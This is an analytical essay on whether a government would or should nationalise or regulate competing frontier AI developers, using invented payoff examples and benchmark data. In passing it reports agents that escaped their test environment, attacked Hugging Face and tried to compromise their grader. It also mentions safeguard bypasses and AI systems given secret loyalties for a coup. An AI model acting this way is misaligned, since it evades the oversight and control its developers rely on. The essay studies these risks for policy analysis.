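Developers may want such a law. Amodei argued in November 2026 that only a legal mandate would "ensure universal compliance" with limits on AI development, according to Ya Libnan. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, saying that large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but smaller makers of specialised models could not. If Sacks is right, a law that applied to every developer would also reduce the number of competitors. But eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight in September,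 there were no new laws.

Rules are especially useful to a government that wants to deny others access to AI. Smith imagines a teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards, has it design a deadly virus, and gets a laboratory to make a sample and post it to him. The teenager could use any sufficiently capable agent, whichever company made it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that controlling every company with a dangerous capability is worth 100 to a government and that each takeover costs 10. Controlling only some of them is worth nothing, because any of the others could release the capability. If one company has it, the government nets 90 by taking that company over. If five companies have it, the government has to take over all five and nets 50. The extra developers make a takeover less attractive but still well worth doing.

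Now suppose that open-weight copies of the capability will soon follow. Control would then only delay the capability's spread, so it would be worth 30 to the government, less than the 50 that five takeovers would cost. But a rule that stopped all five companies from releasing the capability, at a cost of 3 per company, would still give the government a net gain of 30 − 15 = 15.

A rule that worked this well would also have been better than takeovers before the copies appeared, with a net value of 85 against 50. Takeovers make sense only if they achieve something that a rule does not, such as better protection against theft or more certainty that a company obeys. So suppose instead that a rule secures only 60% of the value of full control. Without open-weight copies, the two compare as follows:

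| Companies holding the capability | Net value of taking over all of them | Net value of a rule for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 57 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 |
| 6 | 40 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | −100 | 0 |

A takeover is much better than a rule when there is one developer, but a rule is slightly better when there are six, and it remains worth having until there are 20. Adding developers therefore shifts control from a takeover to a rule well before it removes the reason for control.

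In this example, the arrival of open-weight copies lowers the value of takeover by 70, while going from one developer to five lowers it by 40. With copies and five developers, even the imperfect rule yields a net gain of only 3. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore matters, and later measurements of it will show how much a government could hope to gain.

The example leaves out the loss of staff and customers after a seizure. A government that wants nobody to have the models may not mind that loss, but it would still worry that researchers who left could rebuild the capability elsewhere. Aschenbrenner expected the government project he described to restrict researchers' freedom to leave.

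### Playing developers off against one another

It is hard for any developer to keep refusing a government that has several willing suppliers. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon only hours after publicly supporting Anthropic's refusal.

A second invented example shows how this can happen even when every developer dislikes what the government wants. Suppose each developer places a value of 9 on a particular use of AI not happening. The contract allowing this use is worth 8, split equally among the developers that accept it. A developer with no rivals would refuse, because 9 is more than 8.

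A developer with one rival can prevent the use by refusing only if the rival refuses too. Suppose refusing is worth 9 to the developer if the rival also refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while accepting is worth 8 and 4 in the same two cases. If the developer thinks the rival is 90% likely to refuse, refusing is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and accepting is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, so it still refuses. But with four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them refuse falls to about 66%. Refusing is then worth about 5.9 and accepting about 6.6, so the developer accepts a contract that it would have preferred nobody to sign. This supports Patel's concession that competition does not protect the limits a developer sets.

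The government threatens no one in this example, and Altman said it had not threatened OpenAI either. OpenAI got some limits written into its agreement. But Fortune reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, dismissed these as "window dressing" on a deal that allowed use for all lawful purposes.

### The few suppliers behind every developer

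The leading developers compete with one another, but they buy computing power from a much smaller group of companies. When Pete Hegseth announced Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation, he said no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Thompson pointed out that Anthropic relies on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have Pentagon contracts, and assumed the same was true of Nvidia. Smith thought rigorous enforcement of the ban could have put Anthropic out of business.

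Having rivals would not have protected Anthropic from this, and might have made its position worse. Google both sells computing power to Anthropic and competes with it, so if Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose a customer but might gain some of Anthropic's users.

The law seems to have given Hegseth less power than he claimed. Thompson read it as covering only work under government contracts, which would let Amazon keep hosting Claude for everyone else. A government also has reasons not to push its cloud suppliers too far, since it depends on them. For example, Claude reached classified users partly through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud.

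Cloud companies can also report on AI developers to the government. The Cairo Review cites public reporting suggesting that Amazon's cloud division told American officials about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, and predicts that such companies will become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. If a few cloud companies watch how every developer's models behave, the government can learn about all the developers without putting officials in each one.

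The chip market is even more concentrated. Convergence Analysis put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80% in 2024. It saw no feasible way for the government to take full ownership of a company that size, but controlling the company's sales is much easier. Dubach recounts that in December 2025 Trump announced Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China, subject to a 25% levy. A government that can decide which countries may buy a chip, and on what terms, has considerable influence over who can train large models.

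Using this influence heavily could drive customers elsewhere. The Cairo Review warns that each time Washington tightens its control over releases, open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, become more attractive because customers see them as harder for American officials to switch off.

### Rivalry with China

Even if American developers compete fiercely with one another, the government may fear that China will overtake them. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. Proper security would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, which he thought only the government could provide.

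*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI." If theft is the main fear, having more developers does not protect them from state control, because each one gives spies another place to steal from.

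Each country's response can increase the other's fear. The Cairo Review argues that if the United States treats its developers as a means of keeping AI from China, Beijing will conclude that they are part of an American security project. Both governments then have more reason to take control of their laboratories. Thompson sees a more violent possibility in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. If China were cut off from those chips, it would lose less by destroying TSMC, and it could try to prevent every other country from having the advanced AI it could not have itself. Competition among American companies would not reduce one state's motive to deny AI to another.

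But foreign rivalry is also a reason to leave developers alone. A takeover that drove away researchers or slowed their work would help China, and Convergence Analysis expected American policymakers to see it that way. The Trump administration also has not consistently acted as if rivalry with China justified any measure. It scrapped a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed the H200 sales.

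### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Thompson himself pointed out that governments can track and intercept the material for a nuclear bomb, but cannot reliably do the same with a model's trained parameters, which are computer files. Dubach adds that methods spread too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 after spending a fraction of what the leading American laboratories spent.

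Frontier AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in how it is funded. The Manhattan Project was a government programme from the start, whereas frontier AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which companies can afford to invest only if they sell to everyone. Thompson compares this to Intel's early years, when Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but refused to design them exclusively for it, because only the commercial market was large enough to fund better ones. A government that took over the AI developers would have to keep their commercial customers or find the money itself.

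Smith accepts that AI will probably be a powerful weapon. He suspects that AI agents have escaped weapons laws mainly because nobody has yet used one for a massacre, and he thinks someone eventually will. He allows, though, that agents may be valuable enough to deserve the same treatment as cars. A driver can kill many people by steering into a crowd, but governments let the public own cars because restricting them as tightly as guns would devastate the economy.

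These differences weaken the case for taking over companies more than the case for controlling them. Seizing a company is less effective when its software is easy to copy, but easy copying may also make a government more anxious about what developers release.

### What a state could do and what it will do

Thompson gives law a smaller role than his critics do. Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, objected that by threatening to ruin Anthropic rather than just cancelling its contract, the government showed every investor that private property counted for nothing once officials mentioned national security. Gruber complained that Congress was absent from the affair. Thompson's own remedy for surveillance also depends on Congress, although he admits that it rarely passes meaningful laws on technology.

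People can also want elected officials to have the final say and still oppose coercion. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had spent years calling for more government oversight of frontier AI, but he condemned the designation as an attempt at "corporate murder". Wiblin (2026) discusses whether this made him a hypocrite. An elected government can make its rules through legislation, and companies can challenge its actions in court, as the steel owners did in 1952.

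Thompson predicted in March 2026 that Anthropic would have to submit or be broken. In early December, Amodei was still running Anthropic, the company was still contesting the designation in court, and the NSA was still using Mythos. Thompson could reply that AI is not yet powerful enough to force the choice. That may be right, but then his prediction cannot be proved wrong until AI reaches a level of power that he does not define.

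*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, like *Soft Nationalization*, challenges Aschenbrenner's forecast. It accepts his premises that AI will soon be able to do all cognitive work and will be essential to military competition, but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. Even an alarmed government might settle for the milder measures that Convergence Analysis described.

A government can prepare for a takeover without deciding to carry one out. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review sees this as an early sign of contingency planning, but judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a crisis arriving soon and on officials concluding that their existing measures are too weak to deal with it.

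## The case that competition itself calls for government control

Whether a government should take over AI developers is a separate question from whether it will. One reason to think it should not is that no developer has a monopoly. When a single company supplies a town's water, residents can't switch if it raises prices or neglects the pipes, so governments usually own or closely regulate such companies. Customers of one AI developer can move to another. Dwarkesh Patel accepts that an organisation with a runaway lead should not be private, but this justification for control does not apply while several developers remain close together.

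The argument works for harms that customers notice and can escape by switching, but much less well for harms to everyone else. Someone who dies from a virus that an AI system helped to design may never have bought anything from the system's developer. If customers reward speed and low prices, competition could make such harms more likely. There are three main arguments that it does: rivals cut corners on safety, each extra developer adds another chance of a disastrous release, and more developers give thieves more places to steal from.

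### Cutting corners and competing on safety

Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. A developer that spends three more months testing a model earns nothing from it in that time and may lose customers to a rival that tested less. If every developer reasons this way, they all test less than they would like. Karpf agrees on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and calls the current race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes.

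Amodei was reacting partly to an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

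The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents, but not that competition caused it. A government project could make the same mistake, especially if it was racing another country. OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly.

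Companies also compete to look safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Forethought gives other examples, such as developers examining each other's systems for faults, or building safer products because customers want them.

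This last incentive works only if customers can tell which products are safer. A business can see when a model makes mistakes in its accounts, but it can't easily see whether the same model would help a terrorist or deceive its testers. Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence over its rivals' practices when it is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right, persuading rivals to copy those standards does not make up for the extra speed.

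### Five developers, five chances of disaster

Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent, meaning that one developer's failure would not make another's more likely. Each developer then has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

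1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

With ten developers, the total risk would be about 18.3%. The 2% is invented, but if the assumptions hold, five developers create nearly five times the total risk of one whenever the risk from each is small.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. The leading developers train similar networks on much of the same public text, hire from the same pool of researchers and borrow each other's methods. If a common training method taught models to hide their mistakes, it might do so at every company that used it. Amodei says incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents may have a shared cause, but the companies could also have made separate mistakes.

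The table shows what happens if some of each developer's 2% risk comes from a flaw they all share. In the middle row, there is a 1% chance of a flaw that causes all five to fail, and each developer also has about a 1% chance of failing through its own mistake.

| Share of each developer's risk that is common to all | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
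| Half | 5.9% | about 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one system fails but raise the chance that all of them fail together. If a single failure would kill everyone, only the chance of at least one failure (middle column) matters, and five developers with identical flaws are no more dangerous than one. If society could survive one failure, the chance that all the systems fail (last column) matters too. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, and that defence would fail if all the systems had the same flaw.

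The calculation also assumes that merging five developers would leave only one chance of catastrophe. But if the risk comes from each release, a single project that released five models, each with a 2% risk, would be as dangerous as five companies that released one each. A merger reduces the risk only if it leads to fewer dangerous releases or more care over each one. It might do both, since the project would have no domestic rival to beat. But a merged project careless enough to have a 10% chance of catastrophe would be slightly more dangerous than the five separate companies.

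Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a fair objection to the 2% figure, but the calculation still works if the figure depends on people's choices. It also shows how little one careful company can achieve alone. If one of the five developers reduced its risk to zero, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from 9.6% to 7.8%. A rule that halved every developer's risk would reduce it to 4.9%. The example therefore supports a rule for all developers more clearly than it supports a takeover.

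### More places to steal from

A thief needs to succeed only once, so a spy who fails at four companies may still get a dangerous model from the fifth.

Forethought agrees that a merger would remove some of these weak points, and that a merged project would have more money and government help to protect the rest. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. It is unclear whether the stronger defences would outweigh the stronger attacks. A merger would probably do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

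The government could instead provide or require strong security at each company. If developers had to meet a very high standard, they would have a large financial incentive to meet it. This would cost more than protecting one site, but the state wouldn't have to run anything. The remaining argument for a merger is that some defences might be impossible to repeat at five companies. Researchers at Forethought saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they said they were not security experts.

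### Why rivals ask a government to slow them down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They believed that AI might soon automate much of AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

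The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and that they disagreed among themselves about much else. Amodei signed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording.

In September, Amodei went further and proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

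An example with two developers and invented payoffs shows why competitors might want government control. Each payoff counts both a developer's profits and its fear of a disaster.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows down | 8 | 2 |
| The developer races | 10 | 5 |

If its rival slows down, a developer gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 2 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 5 each, though each would get 8 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government can change the outcome by imposing a penalty of 4 on any developer that races. Racing then yields 6 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival races, so slowing down is better in both cases.

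The government needs to be able to detect and punish racing, but it doesn't need to own either company. Developers that expect to get 8 each under such a law have no reason to give up their businesses. The five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay fit this description and would all leave the companies in private hands. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a controlled overall pace of progress.

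A merger would also solve this dilemma, because a single owner of both developers would choose the 8s. But if China is still racing, the merged project faces the same dilemma with China, and the American government cannot impose a penalty on China.

Developers could try to agree among themselves to pause, without a law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why their lawyers might advise against it. He describes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody finds a way to make them safe.

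If each company decides for itself whether to stop, antitrust law raises little difficulty, but no company can rely on the others to stop. A formal agreement would be more reliable, but it would be a promise between competitors to withhold what they sell. The Supreme Court ruled against the court-appointed lawyers in Washington for a similar promise. The parts of the plan that would make it work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

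Companies that agreed to pause AI development could break antitrust law even if their motive was safety. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a carefully monitored AI pause, but the companies could spend years in court before they knew. If Congress required them to stop at a certain level of danger, most of this legal risk would disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Competitors therefore have a reason to want a government to act even when they all agree with one another.

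*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective method. But he also thought that laws would take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits, Miller (2026) reported in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

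Critics doubt the motives of Anthropic's chief executive in proposing to slow the race down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks and The American Conservative say the rules would favour large companies over new ones. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the proposal was made. A private agreement on speed would also revive the argument about monopoly, because customers who disliked the agreed pace would have no other developer to switch to.

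Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who would not profit from a cartel have asked for the same thing. A week before Amodei's essay, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. The lawmakers blamed the danger on the developers' rush and thought coordinated efforts to control the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

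So far the federal government has not wanted to restrain AI developers. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. If competitors need a government to restrain them but the government prefers to race, putting their laboratories under its direct control could make the problem worse.

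### One Western project or several

In a December 2024 paper for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having one Western AGI project with having several, considering racing among Western developers, racing with China, security, and the concentration of power. They argue that a merger would probably reduce racing within the West, but by less than one might expect, because teams inside a single project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies.

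The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, its lead might grow, and a country with a larger lead has more room to slow down later, when AI becomes most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and it might also try to hold back the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project too. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead.

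A single project would also hold far more power than any one of several developers. Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to limit that power, such as letting many private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The government could also restrict the project's freedom to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media. But these limits would last only as long as the people in charge kept them, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

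They tentatively oppose a merger because of this danger and because they expect its gains in safety and security to be fairly small. They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable.

This verdict depends on several judgements that could be wrong, including that governments can regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Two years later, Congress had passed no law to slow the leading developers, which weakens the case for keeping them separate. But a government that cannot pass a safety law may also be unable to run a laboratory safely. The paper acknowledges that either arrangement needs a competent government to work well, so the two are likely to succeed or fail together.

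The answer also depends on which disaster one fears most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50%, and that a merger would greatly reduce it, might accept a higher risk of dictatorship in return.

They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well each is designed. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies. Or a central body could require separate developers to get its approval before training much more capable AI. The second design is close to what Amodei wants, and it would deal with much of the race to the bottom without creating one all-powerful laboratory.

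### How a single project could help a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden, examines the danger of concentrated power in more detail. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do this work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

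The paper describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public until the coup. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup, hack opponents or develop new weapons.

A centralised project close to the president would make all three easier. No rival company would have equally strong systems to resist with, and fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty. The president already commands the armed forces and would appoint many of the officials meant to supervise the project. A takeover that officials justified as protection from dangerous companies could therefore remove some of the public's protection against abuse by the government.

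Private control has a similar danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical company executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to a new AI system and gradually uses it to gain power. Five companies have more executives who might try this than one does. But anyone who tried would face four other developers with similar systems and a government that could buy from those developers. Having several developers may allow more attempts while making each one less likely to succeed.

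The argument about coups is strongest against merging all developers into one project. It is weaker against taking over one company while leaving its rivals independent, and weakest against safety rules enforced by courts and outside inspectors. But a president who could personally decide which companies may release their models would gain some of the same power without taking over any of them.

### Who should own the profits

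Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI industry so that it shares in the profits. The usual arguments for public ownership are that AI models learned from the work of millions of people who were never paid for it, and that workers may lose their wages while shareholders grow rich. Neither argument depends on the number of AI companies, since a writer whose books trained five models has at least as strong a claim as one whose books trained a single model.

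Competition affects how much profit there is to share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monopoly would earn $200 billion a year. A 5% public stake would bring in $10 billion. If five rivals cut their prices until their combined profits were $80 billion, the same stake would bring in $4 billion, and customers would keep much of the difference in profits through lower prices. These savings would partly replace the public's dividend, but they would go to people and businesses that use a lot of AI, including foreign ones, and might do little for a worker who had lost a job.

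A government could also tax the profits without owning shares. Shares have an advantage while a company is growing quickly but earning little, because their value can rise long before there is much profit to tax. Karpf notes that Anthropic had only two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026. But shares, even non-voting ones, would give the state the conflict of interest that Kalash warned about.

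Spencer Ackerman argued for nationalisation in the news outlet Zeteo in October 2026, and his case is more about power than money. He believes AI is a weapon of mass destruction. If so, sharing its profits more fairly does not make it safe, and control by five oligarchs is hardly better than control by one. But giving the state control helps only if the state is more trustworthy than the oligarchs. People who want public ownership because they distrust concentrated private power have to explain why a president with the same systems would be less dangerous.

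In his essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer recounts earlier demands for government control. That history is a reason to be sceptical of the latest demand, though it does not prove that every earlier one was mistaken. His warning that nationalisation would destroy competition is a strong argument against a centralised project, but a much weaker one against the government taking a small stake in every company, because the companies could all still compete. Even fierce competition would not compensate people harmed by a product they never bought.

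## Whether rival developers stay close enough to replace one another

A government gains from taking over the leading developer only if the leader's advantage over its best willing rival is larger than what the takeover would waste. Nobody has measured that advantage by its value to a government. But several organisations publish test scores for the models, which show roughly how far apart the developers are and how quickly one catches up with another.

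### Putting models on one scale

A single test is a poor guide over time, because one that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats each test as having a difficulty D and a slope s, and each model as having a capability C. The share of a test that a model should get right is then

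1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one at 155 would score 73%. A model at 165 would score 95%, and one at 170 would score 98%. The same five-point difference in capability changes the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 3 near the top, so an easy test can make unequal models look equal. Epoch estimates the capabilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tests together, and gives more credit for good results on harder tests.

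Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Equal gains on the scale may not be equally useful. *General capability*, a critique of such scales, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not increase intelligence as much as going from 85 to 100. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, though Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

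### How close the leaders are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. Epoch AI found that the new leaders held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

Epoch counts a change of lead whenever one model overtakes another, even if the same company made both, so its count makes the race between companies look more fluid than it is. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from the company's own o1-mini, and together the two models kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. Epoch's scores suggest that OpenAI led again from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead. Epoch also counts a change of lead when the improvement is within the margin of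 error.

A company can lead for a long time without becoming irreplaceable, as long as a rival is close behind. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for June 2026. The last column converts the gaps into time, using Epoch's separate finding that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
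| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Z.ai (Chinese, open-weight) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, but the other American developers were well behind, and xAI's model scored below several Chinese open-weight ones. If both leaders had refused the same request that month, the government would have had to accept a model about five months behind theirs. These gaps are rough estimates. Epoch's uncertainty range is 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 153 to 163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the true gap between those two models could be much smaller.

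The top two were still level in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, found that GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Both scored 53, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 and the best open-weight models 44, according to results reproduced by The Code, a newsletter. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the second-ranked model on the index in November. The frequent releases also keep prices down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Astra launched at the same price as Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic then charged 20% less for Fable 5.1's successor.

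Public benchmark scores measure only the version of a model that the public can buy. When Anthropic's safety filters stop Fable 5 from answering, a weaker model can answer instead. This happened on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A government considering a takeover would want the model without those filters, and that version's advantage over a rival's model could be larger than the published scores imply.

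### What anyone can download

If every developer refused to supply the government, it could still run the best open-weight model on its own computers. The government's outside option is therefore worth at least as much as that model.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It used a lenient test that counts an open model as having caught up with an older leading closed model unless the closed model is clearly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

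It is unclear whether this lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), using other organisations' data, had described the lag as shrinking over two years to between four and eight months. The true lag may be larger than Epoch's figure, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that the models' developers could not prepare for.

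Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Pentagon might not trust them with classified work. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

### Level overall, far apart in hacking

Two models can have the same average score but very different strengths. The clearest example is hacking, where a government may badly want the best model.

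AISI tests whether an AI agent can take control of a simulated network on its own. The network has several computers with weaknesses, and the agent has to find and carry out a chain of steps to attack them. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish such an attack, in April 2026. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10 runs, which suggests that a rival needed only about a month to catch up. But on a second AISI network, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and every other model finished none.

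Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking tests into an index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was only about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap, so the four-month gap is uncertain, but Epoch concluded that Mythos was much better at turning a known weakness into a working attack. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos, or used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

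The gaps between other developers can be even harder to see in a general score. Claude Opus 4.8 was less than four points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark on Epoch's general index. But when the security company Irregular tested whether agents could complete a hacking attack from beginning to end, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs and Muse Spark in none.

Finding weaknesses in software is a different skill, and Mythos's advantage there is less clear. After Anthropic let partners use Mythos to check their code, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false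 alarms.

Officials at the National Security Agency said that patching the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, and Epoch's evidence partly supports them. Mythos is better at judging which flaws are serious and raises fewer false alarms, which saves skilled staff a lot of time. But an agency that mainly needs to find flaws may have closer substitutes for Mythos than one that needs to exploit them.

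AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. It regards this delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Users can remove a published model's safeguards, though they may not need to. The Decoder reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to take software apart for analysis but complied when testers asked again.

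The same lag limits what a government can achieve by taking over developers to keep a capability from others. Seizing every closed developer would keep a new hacking ability out of general circulation for perhaps four to seven months, minus the time the seizures took. That might still be worth a lot if the government used the time to protect power stations and hospitals. But a rule delaying release could provide the same time without the state having to run five companies.

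### Equal ability is not readiness

A government needs time to switch suppliers, even after a rival's model scores as well as the one it uses. Before the military can use a model for secret work, it has to approve the model and the computers it runs on, and some of the supplier's engineers need security clearances. Other engineers have to connect the model to the databases and software that staff already use, and those staff then have to learn what the model gets wrong. Claude was on classified networks early, which gave Anthropic an advantage over its rivals regardless of how their models scored.

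Suppose all this takes six months. At 14 points a year, the best models improve by seven points in that time, which is more than the June gap between OpenAI and Google. If the approval covers only one version of the model, the government will always be using an older version than the public can buy. The top model changes every seven weeks, but that then matters little to the government because it can't replace its supplier that often.

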